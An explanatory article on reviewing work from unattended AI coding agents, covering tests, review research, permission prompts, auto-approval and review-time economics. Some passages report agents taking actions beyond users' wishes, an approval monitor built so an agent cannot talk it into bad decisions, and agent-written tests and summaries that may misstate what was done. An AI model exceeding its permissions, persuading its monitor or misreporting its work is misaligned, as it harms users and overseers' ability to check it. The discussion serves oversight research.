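# Human review of unattended AI coding agents, and why the agent's own tests become the only checked evidence

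## How code changes are reviewed and tested

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared code. Software teams combine this with automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the results with expected ones. Until recently, people wrote all the code, tests and review comments, but coding agents now do part of that work. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces of such agents. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

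An agent can work unattended and then hand over a finished change, sometimes with tests it wrote itself. How much anyone can know about that change depends on what review and testing can establish, so this section starts with a change made by a person.

### One change, from instruction to release

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free and charges 4.90 euros below that. A customer complains that she paid for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. A programmer gets the instruction to fix this, finds the function that computes the fee, and sees that it tests for "greater than 50" where the shop's rule needs "greater than or equal to 50". She adds one character. The software that keeps the history of the code can display her work as a diff, meaning the lines that a change adds to and removes from the code:

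```
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The last line is unchanged and is included for context.

So far the fix exists only in the programmer's own copy. To add it to the team's shared code, she opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before anyone merges it. The pull request contains the diff and usually a few sentences explaining the reason for it. In most projects, opening one also triggers a server to build the program and run automated checks. The most important is the test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Other checks cover formatting or known security weaknesses.

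Meanwhile, a colleague reads the diff, may ask questions about it, and either approves the change or sends it back. Someone then merges the approved change into the code that the whole team builds on. Finally, a release delivers the merged code to customers. Teams differ in which of these steps they enforce, but many block merging until the tests pass and at least one person has approved the change.

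### What a test checks

A careful programmer would add a test to the same pull request, so that the fault cannot quietly return. It needs three lines:

```
total = 50
fee = shipping_fee(total)
assert fee == 0
```

The top line sets an input, the middle line runs the code on it, and the bottom line compares the answer with 0. The test fails if the two differ. The 0 is the test oracle, the part of a test that defines the correct result.

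The oracle has to come from a source other than the code, which in this example is the shop's rule. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions for coding agents to derive each expected result from the reported issue, "never from what the code currently returns". If the programmer had run the old function on 50 and copied its result into the bottom line of her test, the test would have required a fee of 4.90 euros and would have failed as soon as someone fixed the bug.

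The same instructions prescribe test-driven development. The agent first writes a test and runs it against the old code, where it should fail ("red") because of the bug and not because of an unrelated mistake such as a missing file. After seeing that failure, the agent writes the smallest change that makes the test pass ("green"). The first run matters because a test that has never failed might pass whether or not the bug is fixed.

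Programmers also call a whole change "green" when it has passed every automated test and check that ran on it. A green change can still contain bugs that those tests and checks miss. Suppose the shop's suite already held two tests, one with an order of 20 euros and one with an order of 80. Both passed on the faulty code, so the bug reached customers. The new test, with an order of 50 euros, catches that bug but can miss others. For example, a faulty fix that gave free shipping at exactly 50 euros and from 60 upwards would pass all three tests but still charge shipping on an order of 55.

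Passing tests also do not show that the oracle, the expected result they check against, was right. If the shop meant 50 euros after discounts, the programmer has tested the wrong rule and the tests still pass. Tests can also pass when none of them runs the changed lines, when the code is unreadable, or when nobody wanted the change. Still, a good suite catches problems that a reader of the diff will easily miss, such as a small edit that breaks a function in a distant file, and it runs the same checks on every change.

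### What human review was for

Formal code review dates to 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure used at IBM. A team of about four people (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) worked through an overview, individual preparation, an inspection meeting, rework and a follow-up. At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, explained every piece of logic and every branch to the others. The team looked for errors and left solutions for later. Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that. For systems software, one round took 90 to 100 person-hours.

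Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from producing the results specified beforehand. His inspectors therefore checked the work against a written specification, much as a test checks a program's output against an expected result. In one systems project, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all the errors developers reported, before anyone ran a test on a machine. The share was 82% for a business program at the insurer Aetna. Both figures exclude errors that nobody noticed, and Fagan warned that his data could not represent every situation.

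Few teams could do this for every change, and it gave way to a lighter procedure in which a colleague reads the diff in a review tool when there is time. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird studied this kind of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 people as they reviewed, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

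Among the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, and 39% ranked code improvement first. Code improvement covers readability, consistency and the team's conventions, and interviewees said that at least one reviewer usually checked for those. Fewer than a tenth of the programmers put spreading knowledge first, though all but one of the interviewees brought it up unprompted. A similar number chose awareness of what the rest of the team was doing. One developer copied in the team's mailing list so that everyone would hear about his change before he made it. A tester reading a colleague's new feature noticed that he could use it in his own work. For managers, awareness also meant that nobody should be able to change the product in secret.

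Reviewers outside Microsoft also use code review to teach. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a count by Feng and colleagues, who found educational guidance in about 27% of the open-source pull requests they examined.

The comments matched the stated motives rather poorly. Bacchelli and Bird classed 29% of the 570 comments as code improvements and only 14% as about defects. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned logical errors, six high-level problems, and five security. The logical errors were typically simple, such as a corner case the author had overlooked. The shop's missing equals sign is an error of this kind.

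Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding a change. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of a review was working out why the author had made the change. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, tried out the code or sent an e-mail, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person.

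Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions, again from Microsoft. About 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The reviewer's familiarity with the code mattered here too. Developers found only a third of the comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third review of it.

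The title of that paper is stronger than its numbers support. In *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, the blog Entropic Thoughts correctly objects that the 15% figure does not measure the rate at which reviewers detect defects. A reviewer who writes twenty comments, three of them about defects, may have caught every defect in the change or one in ten, and a count of comments cannot show which without the total number of defects. For the same reason, the Microsoft figures do not contradict Fagan's. Fagan measured a share of the known errors, whereas the Microsoft figures are shares of the comments, from a review procedure that took much less effort.

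The older research does support the claims that everyday review finds fewer deep defects than reviewers expect and that it works better when the reviewer knows the code. Monperrus (2026) goes much further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can, and that teams should stop requiring human review of routine changes. His position paper presents no new data. It relies on the Microsoft work for the claim that human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs, but a percentage of comments is not enough evidence for that claim.

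### How a coding agent works

The shop could instruct a coding agent to fix the code so that orders of exactly 50 euros ship free, and to make sure the tests pass. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model this instruction and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a request, such as to search the code for the word "shipping". The harness carries out the request, in some set-ups after asking the user for permission. It then adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

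A coding agent can be simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small agent built for teaching, whose central loop is 18 lines of code. Ark gives the model five tools: listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests, and finishing. Commercial agents have more tools, and some can run any command a programmer could type.

In a repair task, the agent usually edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes test runs as the agent's primary feedback channel, although it also mentions Agentless, a system that gets competitive results without this repetition. The agent uses the test suite to guide its work, and whoever has to accept the result then relies on the same suite for reassurance. If the suite has no test for an order of 50 euros, the agent may write one, in which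 case the same model has chosen the input, written the code and decided what result counts as correct.

The model also determines when the work is over. Ark's loop ends when the model calls the finishing tool, or with an error when it reaches a fixed limit on rounds. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, an ordinary turn likewise ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. In the guide's example, a person then checks the result by hand.

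How much a person sees before that point varies. In a supervised run, a person approves or corrects the agent's edits as the agent makes them. The shop's programmer would see the new comparison before it entered the file and could step in if the agent started rewriting the discount rules instead.

In an unattended run, no person looks at the work until the change is finished. The user has typically set the harness to accept every request from the model, and the next thing she can look at is a diff or a complete pull request.

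Agents were already opening pull requests in large numbers by the middle of 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collected 456,535 of them from five agents, and describes the developer's remaining role as setting goals and permissions and reviewing the final changes. By reading the diff closely, reviewers can still do much of what they did for a colleague's change, although they haven't seen the agent's run and have no colleague to ask about it. When they are short of time, they can instead approve the change after looking only at the green mark that shows its tests passed.

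*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in its GitHub sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% or so that is usual for human work. But a recorded review doesn't show that anyone read the change closely. If nobody reads the diff, the agent's own tests may be the only evidence anyone checks.

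## What the reviewer no longer sees when an agent runs unattended

Even a reviewer who reads every line of an agent's pull request knows less about it than someone who followed the run. How much less depends on which of roughly four ways of working with the agent was used.

| Way of working | What the person sees | When the person can stop an error | What the person must reconstruct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
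| Approving each edit | Every edit and command, before the agent carries it out | Before it enters the code | Little, if she read the requests |
| Watching and interrupting | A stream of messages, edits and test results | During the run, before the agent builds much on the error | Whatever went past unread |
| Reviewing one finished pull request | The diff, the description and the test results | Before the merge | The reasons for the change and the course of the run |
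| Receiving many finished changes | A queue of pull requests | Before each merge, if she gets to it in time | The reasons for every change, and how the changes affect one another |

### Approving and watching

People who approve each edit rarely refuse one. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of those prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

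Anthropic sells the product this result favours, and the testers were not risking their own code. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

A permission prompt mostly concerns whether an action is safe. A reviewer can rightly approve an edit as harmless without asking whether the shop's 50 euros apply before or after discounts. The automated check has the same limit. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a second model judges actions that could do damage, such as deleting shared branches of the code. Edits inside the project folder skip this model because people can review them later through version control. Automatic approval therefore removes a chance for someone to notice a wrong edit and leaves that to the later review.

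Many experienced users have stopped approving each step and watch instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions, and in over 40% by the 750th session. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

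Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder concluded from the same study that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still run without an interruption. Some of the increase may only reflect a different way of stopping the agent, since a new user who approves each action can stop it by refusing.

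In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, according to Claude's own sorting of the reasons. When an agent runs unattended, people can supply that knowledge only at review, when the agent may already have built other code and tests on a mistake.

Even a developer who watches an agent work may not read all the code it writes. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who watches the stream and sometimes looks at key parts but doesn't read most of the code.

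### Receiving finished work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an automated classifier to group tasks from the company's researchers by the estimated time a human would need, not by the agent's running time. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An intervention doesn't prove that the task would have failed without it. But when an agent runs unattended, a reviewer who receives only the finished change has to find any mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected during the work.

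Some companies now collect such changes in batches. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight that try to raise evaluation scores and return finished pull requests by morning. At Adobe, a team that handles pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries has an agent build and verify the pages, and its engineers receive pull requests to review. Both accounts come from Anthropic's page about its own customers, and neither describes how closely the engineers read the pull requests.

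AI companies run agents on a much larger scale. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a September post in which Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. In the same post, Anthropic rated no measured area of its AI research and development as fully autonomous, so a large number of agents doesn't mean that nobody supervises them.

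When agents work in parallel, their changes can conflict even if each passes its tests alone. One agent at the shop might change the free-shipping limit while another rewrites the basket total that the limit applies to. A reviewer who reads the two changes an hour apart may miss the conflict.

### What disappears with the run

Suppose the shop's agent fixes the shipping fee overnight, and the programmer finds the one-character diff in the morning. She can read it in seconds, but it leaves out much of what happened before the change.

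The diff doesn't show the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent could have lowered the limit to 49.99 euros or changed how the basket rounds its totals. If it found a rounding fault and worked around it, the programmer would want to know, because the same fault could affect invoices. In Anthropic's autonomy study, when Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). With no one there to answer, the agent has to choose or give up, and the reviewer may never learn that there was a choice.

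Assumptions are harder to spot because they look like ordinary code. The instruction to ship orders of exactly 50 euros for free leaves open whether discounts come off first. Someone following the run might see the agent open the file with the undiscounted totals and correct the agent at once. Someone reviewing the code in the morning sees only the word `total`, which was there before. Of the times Claude stopped, 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that these may not be the right moments to stop. If the agent doesn't ask about discounts, a person has to think of the question without help.

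The reviewer also doesn't see failed attempts. The agent may have first used the discounted total, seen an invoice test fail, and undone the change. The next person to edit this code would benefit from knowing that invoices depend on the same value. The number of attempts also matters, because a fix that passed on the sixth try may fit the tests better than it fits the shop's rule.

Finally, the reviewer loses the understanding that comes from following the work. Even someone working alongside the agent can lose it, as Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, describes in *Party of One for Code Review!*. Working alone with an agent, he can explore three implementations before lunch, but he loses track of what changed and how the result differs from what he asked for. His former colleagues have their own work, and he can hardly act as the second reader of his own changes.

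Beck still sees two uses for review in this situation: checking that a change does what he intended, and keeping the code's structure simple enough for him and the agent to keep modifying it. He has tried CodeRabbit, an automated review tool whose maker sponsored his newsletter, and values its summaries and diagrams of what he has just done. He would prefer to program with another person, who would push back and make him explain his thinking aloud.

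This is one programmer's experience, but it makes the difference between supervised and unattended runs less clear. A person who is present has a chance to understand the code, but may lose it if the agent works too fast to follow.

The loss matters most when something breaks. Osmani asks how an engineer on call will debug code at two in the morning if its author can't explain why it works. The Microsoft reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study could often ask the author in person. After an unattended run, no person remembers how the change was made, and the agent can answer questions only from the code and whatever record the harness kept.

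### What a log or a summary restores

The log contains the agent's requests to the harness and their results. The reviewer can reconstruct failed attempts quite well from the commands and error messages, but can see a rejected alternative only if the model wrote it down. If the model never stated an assumption, the reviewer has to infer it from the files the agent opened and the values it used.

Somebody also has to read the log, which can be far longer than the diff. Companies with many agents mostly leave this to software. Mint reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and people receive about 50 of them. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not coding mistakes such as a wrong shipping fee, so these figures don't measure code review. They do suggest that keeping every log is much easier than getting people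 to read them.

Most reviewers will read the agent's summary instead of the log. The same model writes the code and the summary from the same record, so a misunderstanding that led to wrong code can also lead to a fluent explanation of why the code is right. "Orders of 50 euros now ship free, and all tests pass" could be true and still leave out discounts, because discounts never came up. A reviewer can rerun the tests to check that they pass. If the agent also claims that a different fix would have broken the invoices, she can confirm that only by trying the fix or finding the attempt in the log.

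Anthropic's engineers addressed a similar problem in their automated approval by removing the agent's own messages from what the approving model reads, so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. They wanted the check to judge ["what the agent did, not what the agent said"]. When they left in the messages and the results of the agent's actions, the check performed worse on a test set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the test set was small and the judge was a model. Still, a person who starts with the agent's summary reads the framing that the engineers removed.

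With so much removed, the approving model could no longer distinguish a job name the agent had looked up from one it had invented. A reviewer who has only the diff faces the same problem with an unfamiliar number in the code, and she needs the log to check where it came from.

### How far practice has moved

Long unattended runs are still a small part of everyday use. In Anthropic's study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The study covered interactive sessions, so it probably leaves out agents that a script starts overnight.

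*AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, combined Claude Code data with GitHub records. It classed a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Of the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had low supervision, compared with 9% of the shortest 90%. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a turn ends when a person steps in, so a long turn can contain little human activity.

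These runs matter to a reviewer because they add so much code. In the same data, long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines on average, against roughly 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. Jellyfish can't tell whether supervision keeps changes small or whether people supervise a different kind of task. The longest turns produced about eleven times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%, but they are so rare that, by these rates, they account for only around 1% of merged pull requests.

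Permission settings have changed faster than the length of runs. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The company planned to make automated approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The user may still be watching a session of this kind, but she can now leave without stopping the work.

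Developers have given up much less of the responsibility for an agent's work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied four early adopters and then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. The early adopters matched the depth of their review to the risk of the change, and all four held themselves accountable for the result. Survey respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The survey reached them through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most of those who named a country worked in Germany, so they don't represent developers in general.

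### The case for leaving the agent alone

Users who run agents without approving each step reasonably complain that dozens of prompts a day break their concentration and soon stop getting real attention. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automated approval because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers to switch the checks off entirely. In the experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them, far more than the testers did.

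The strongest evidence on this side is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap fits the idea that people judge better when they are asked less often and about something that matters, though plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use automated approval ship about 25% more pull requests. That comparison is less useful because the customers chose the setting, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

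Fewer interventions can coincide with better results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. Better models and a better product could explain both changes. The study concludes that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

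That is a good argument against approving each edit, and it favours agreeing on a plan and then watching the run. It gives much less support to overnight work, because an experienced user can't act on her instincts while she is asleep. Her next chance to intervene is the review of the finished pull request.

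## The cost of a review and the limit on reviewer time

An unattended run saves the time that someone would have spent watching the agent, but the programmer then spends part of that time reviewing the agent's work. The longer the review takes, the less time she saves overall.

### Minutes per change

All figures about the shop in this section are illustrative. Suppose its programmer works 480 minutes a day and has enough agents that she never waits for one. A supervised run takes her 10 minutes to write the instruction, 60 to watch and correct the agent, and 10 for a final review, which is short because she has already seen most of the code. If the agent runs unattended, she no longer spends the 60 minutes watching, but a full review takes 40 because she has to work out from the diff what she would have seen during the run. If she only glances at the diff and the green mark, she needs 5.

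| Way of working | Instructing | Watching | Reviewing | Total minutes | Changes in 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6 |
| Unattended, full review | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 9.6 |
| Unattended, glance | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 32 |

If she stops watching the agent but still reviews its work properly, she finishes 3.6 more changes a day. Replacing the proper review with a glance adds another 22.4, so most of the gain comes from dropping that review. She gets this larger gain only if she has also stopped watching. If she kept watching and cut only the final review to 5 minutes, she would finish 6.4 changes a day. Once she stops watching, the review takes up most of the time she still spends, so cutting it has a large effect.

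The time saved depends heavily on the 40-minute estimate for a full review. If a full review took 70 minutes, the unattended run would take 80 minutes of her time, the same as the supervised one. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines with planted faults. Without AI help, a review took 42 minutes on average, and the median review found half of the planted issues. These developers were reading whole programs they had never seen, so 40 minutes seems fair for a moderately large change in unfamiliar code, but it is far too long for the one-character shipping fix.

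The table also leaves out the work that follows a reviewer's comments. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that at Google, a developer spends an average of about 60 minutes actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. An agent can probably do some of that work, such as rewriting a function after a comment, but someone still has to decide whether the comment was right.

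### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

In a team, many people's changes wait for a limited number of reviewers. Let λ be the number of changes that arrive each day, t the minutes needed to review one, R the number of reviewers, and h the minutes that each of them has for reviewing. The utilisation ρ is the share of the available time that the arriving work needs:

ρ = λt / (Rh)

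Suppose the shop has four reviewers with 100 minutes a day each, and a full review takes 40 minutes. The team can review 400 / 40 = 10 changes a day. If 8 changes arrive each day, utilisation is 80%.

The 100 minutes are close to what reviewers report. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, or 72 to 120 minutes a day over a five-day week. Monperrus gives a lower figure for large organisations, 10% to 15% of working hours, which is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day.

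A team at 95% utilisation can review everything that arrives but can still face long delays. Changes arrive irregularly and some take far longer to review than others, so a queue builds up on bad days, and the team has little spare time to clear it. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the team's capacity and λ is the average arrival rate, both in changes per day. With μ = 10, the mean time is half a day at λ = 8 and two days at λ = 9.5, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay. At λ = 10 or more, the mean time has no limit because the queue keeps growing.

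The model treats the team as one fast reviewer and assumes that arrivals and review times are random. Four people working on separate changes would be somewhat slower. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how suddenly delays grow near the limit than for predicting their length in days.

Long queues also create extra work. *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), an essay on AI and code review, reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests, and that after a certain point many waiting changes are too outdated to merge. Reviewers lose any time they have already spent on those changes.

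λ and t can also rise together. At Meta, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of diffs per developer grew by 51% in a year while the number of significant lines in each human-landed diff grew by 105.9%. If review time grew in proportion to the lines, the reviewing work per developer would have tripled.

Few teams let a review queue grow forever, so unless they limit the number of changes, they have to spend less time on each one. Suppose a programmer at the shop hands over 32 unattended changes a day and two colleagues share the reviewing. Each has 100 minutes for 16 changes, or 6.25 minutes per change. Reviewing all 16 in full would take 640 minutes, more than a working day. For comparison, the median developer at Google did four reviews a week in 2018, according to figures in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025).

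The colleague could instead review two changes properly and leave most of the others unread. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) thinks the usual instinct is to skim more, approve more and trust the green check mark, and he warns that this leads teams to ship bugs. He has an interest in the problem because he runs a company that sells software for merging changes, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his claims.

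### What a reviewer finds at different speeds

The best-known figures on code review speed come from a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco that ended in 2006. SmartBear, which made the review tool Cisco used, ran the study, and its summary in CM Crossroads recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can check about 42 lines in 6.25 minutes and about 267 in 40 minutes. The roughly 11,800 lines from an average long, lightly supervised turn in Jellyfish's data would take almost 30 hours at that speed.

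These limits have become rules of thumb, but the evidence for them is weaker than their precision suggests. The study measured reviews by the number of defects found per thousand lines, without knowing how many defects the code contained. A low rate for a large change may therefore mean only that the change held more routine code. Conley, who wrote about the study on his blog, notes that its defect counts come from 300 randomly chosen reviews because the tool's records weren't reliable enough. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The time reviewers spent on the same code also varied widely, and the study found no explanation.

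Research on formal inspections also supports reading slowly. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the optimal inspection speed at about one page of 300 words an hour, which almost nobody would accept for everyday changes. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites Russell's 1991 measurements, in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450, and 0.8% at 750.

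Multiplying each percentage by its speed gives about 5.6, 6.8 and 6 errors an hour. In Russell's data, inspectors found roughly the same number of errors in an hour however fast they read, but fast readers left many more behind. Reading 750 lines would have taken five hours and yielded about 28 errors at the slowest speed, compared with one hour and 6 errors at the fastest. If a reviewer has one hour and far more code than she can read closely, skimming all of it may be as good a use of the hour as reading a fifth of it closely, but it is a poor way to find out whether any particular change is correct. Inspectors may also have read faster because the code was cleaner, in which case reading fast made them miss fewer errors than this comparison implies.

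Spending more time on a review doesn't guarantee closer reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at those passages for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed the same. The experiment did not measure how many faults participants found, so the extra time may have helped in ways that eye movements don't show. One engineer described glancing at such code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise relying on the tests.

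AI review agents also miss more bugs in large changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such agents on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a known bug. The odds that an agent caught the bug fell by about 41% with each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. Human fatigue therefore can't be the only reason reviewers miss more in large changes.

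### When a review pays

A review pays for itself if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the value of the time it takes:

p · d · L > w · t

Here p is the chance that the change contains a defect, d is the chance that the review finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, w is the value of a minute of the reviewer's time, and t is the number of minutes the review takes. For a change that passes its tests, p is the chance of a defect that the tests missed.

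Suppose a change to the shop's shipping fees has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would cost 2,000 euros in refunds and support. A full review finds half of such defects, so it saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 100 euros on average. The review takes 40 minutes at 1.50 euros a minute, so it costs 60 euros, which is less than it saves.

A change to the wording of an internal report might have a 5% chance of a defect that would cost 200 euros. The same full review would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 euros on average and still cost 60 euros. Even a 5-minute glance would cost 7.50 euros, more than the full review would save on average.

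The value of a reviewer's minute depends on what else she could do with it. When she has time to spare, it is roughly what her time costs the shop. When the queue is full, time spent on one change is taken from another. Suppose a 40-minute review of the next change in the queue would avoid 120 euros of losses. Her time is then worth 3 euros a minute, even though her wage hasn't changed. The full review of the shipping change now costs 120 euros and saves 100, so it is no longer worth doing. A 5-minute glance that catches one defect in ten costs 15 euros and saves 20, so it is still worthwhile. A reviewer who glances at changes when the queue is long may therefore be using her time sensibly, even though she knows she will miss most of the defects.

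*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure in a theoretical model. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while scarce expertise and slow feedback raise the cost of checking the result. Some tasks can still be checked, but checking them is no longer worth the cost, and the model predicts that businesses will deploy the unchecked work instead of waiting. The shop's two prices for the same minute show how this could happen without anyone deciding to lower standards.

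In practice, p, the chance of a defect, is the hardest number to estimate. If reviewer time costs 1.50 euros a minute, reviewing the shipping change is worth the cost when p is above 6%, and at 3 euros a minute the threshold rises to 12%. Few reviewers could tell those two chances apart. A green mark encourages them to assume that p is low, and whether they are right depends on how good the tests are.

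A team that counts only outages and refunds will also set L too low and stop reviewing too early. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, by Mäntylä and Lassenius, classified the defects found in 32 industrial and student reviews and concluded that 75% did not affect what the software visibly did. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify, which helps whoever changes the code next and shortens later reviews.

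### Whether teams can find more review time

Teams can change every quantity in these formulas, so reviewer time is not a fixed limit. They can hire people, give reviewers more hours for reviewing, train them, split large changes, or use AI to help them read faster.

Hiring increases *R*, but new developers usually write code as well as review it, and with agents they may submit a lot of it. If every developer submits *a* changes a day and reviews for *h* minutes a day, and each review takes *t* minutes, utilisation is *at/h* regardless of team size. With 40-minute reviews and 100 minutes of reviewing a day, the limit is 2.5 changes per developer per day. At Danjou's company, engineers went from an average of 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. With the same review times, that increase would take a team from about half its capacity to just over the limit.

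Dedicated reviewers would avoid this problem, but the Microsoft research showed that reviewers are much less useful on code that is new to them. Danjou adds that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain areas. For changes in those areas, R is 1 or 2 no matter how many people the company employs.

Spending more hours on review increases h, up to the length of the working day. A programmer who only instructs agents and reviews their changes in full reaches the 9.6 changes in the table, and starting more agents won't raise that number. If concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, she will review fewer than 9.6.

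In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, years of programming experience had no significant effect on how long a review took (t) or on the chance that the reviewer found a planted issue (d), although training should improve both. The sample was small and the programs were new to everyone, so knowing a particular codebase could still help a great deal. But people get to know a codebase largely by working in it, and they do less of that when agents run unattended.

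Splitting a change reduces t and increases λ. Four changes of 100 lines take at least as long to review as one of 400, because the reviewer must understand the purpose of each. But splitting also raises d. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1994 report that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. Splitting doesn't help when the fault is in how the pieces work together, because no single diff shows it.

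AI help could do more than any of these, but the evidence on it conflicts. The most favourable result is in *DeputyDev* (2025), where the makers of a review assistant tested it on more than 200 engineers and report a significant reduction in review time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. If t fell by 23% at the shop, the team's capacity would rise from 10 changes a day to 13. This gain is substantial but happens only once, and a team that then receives 13 changes a day is back at its limit. We also can't tell from a shorter review whether the engineers found as many defects.

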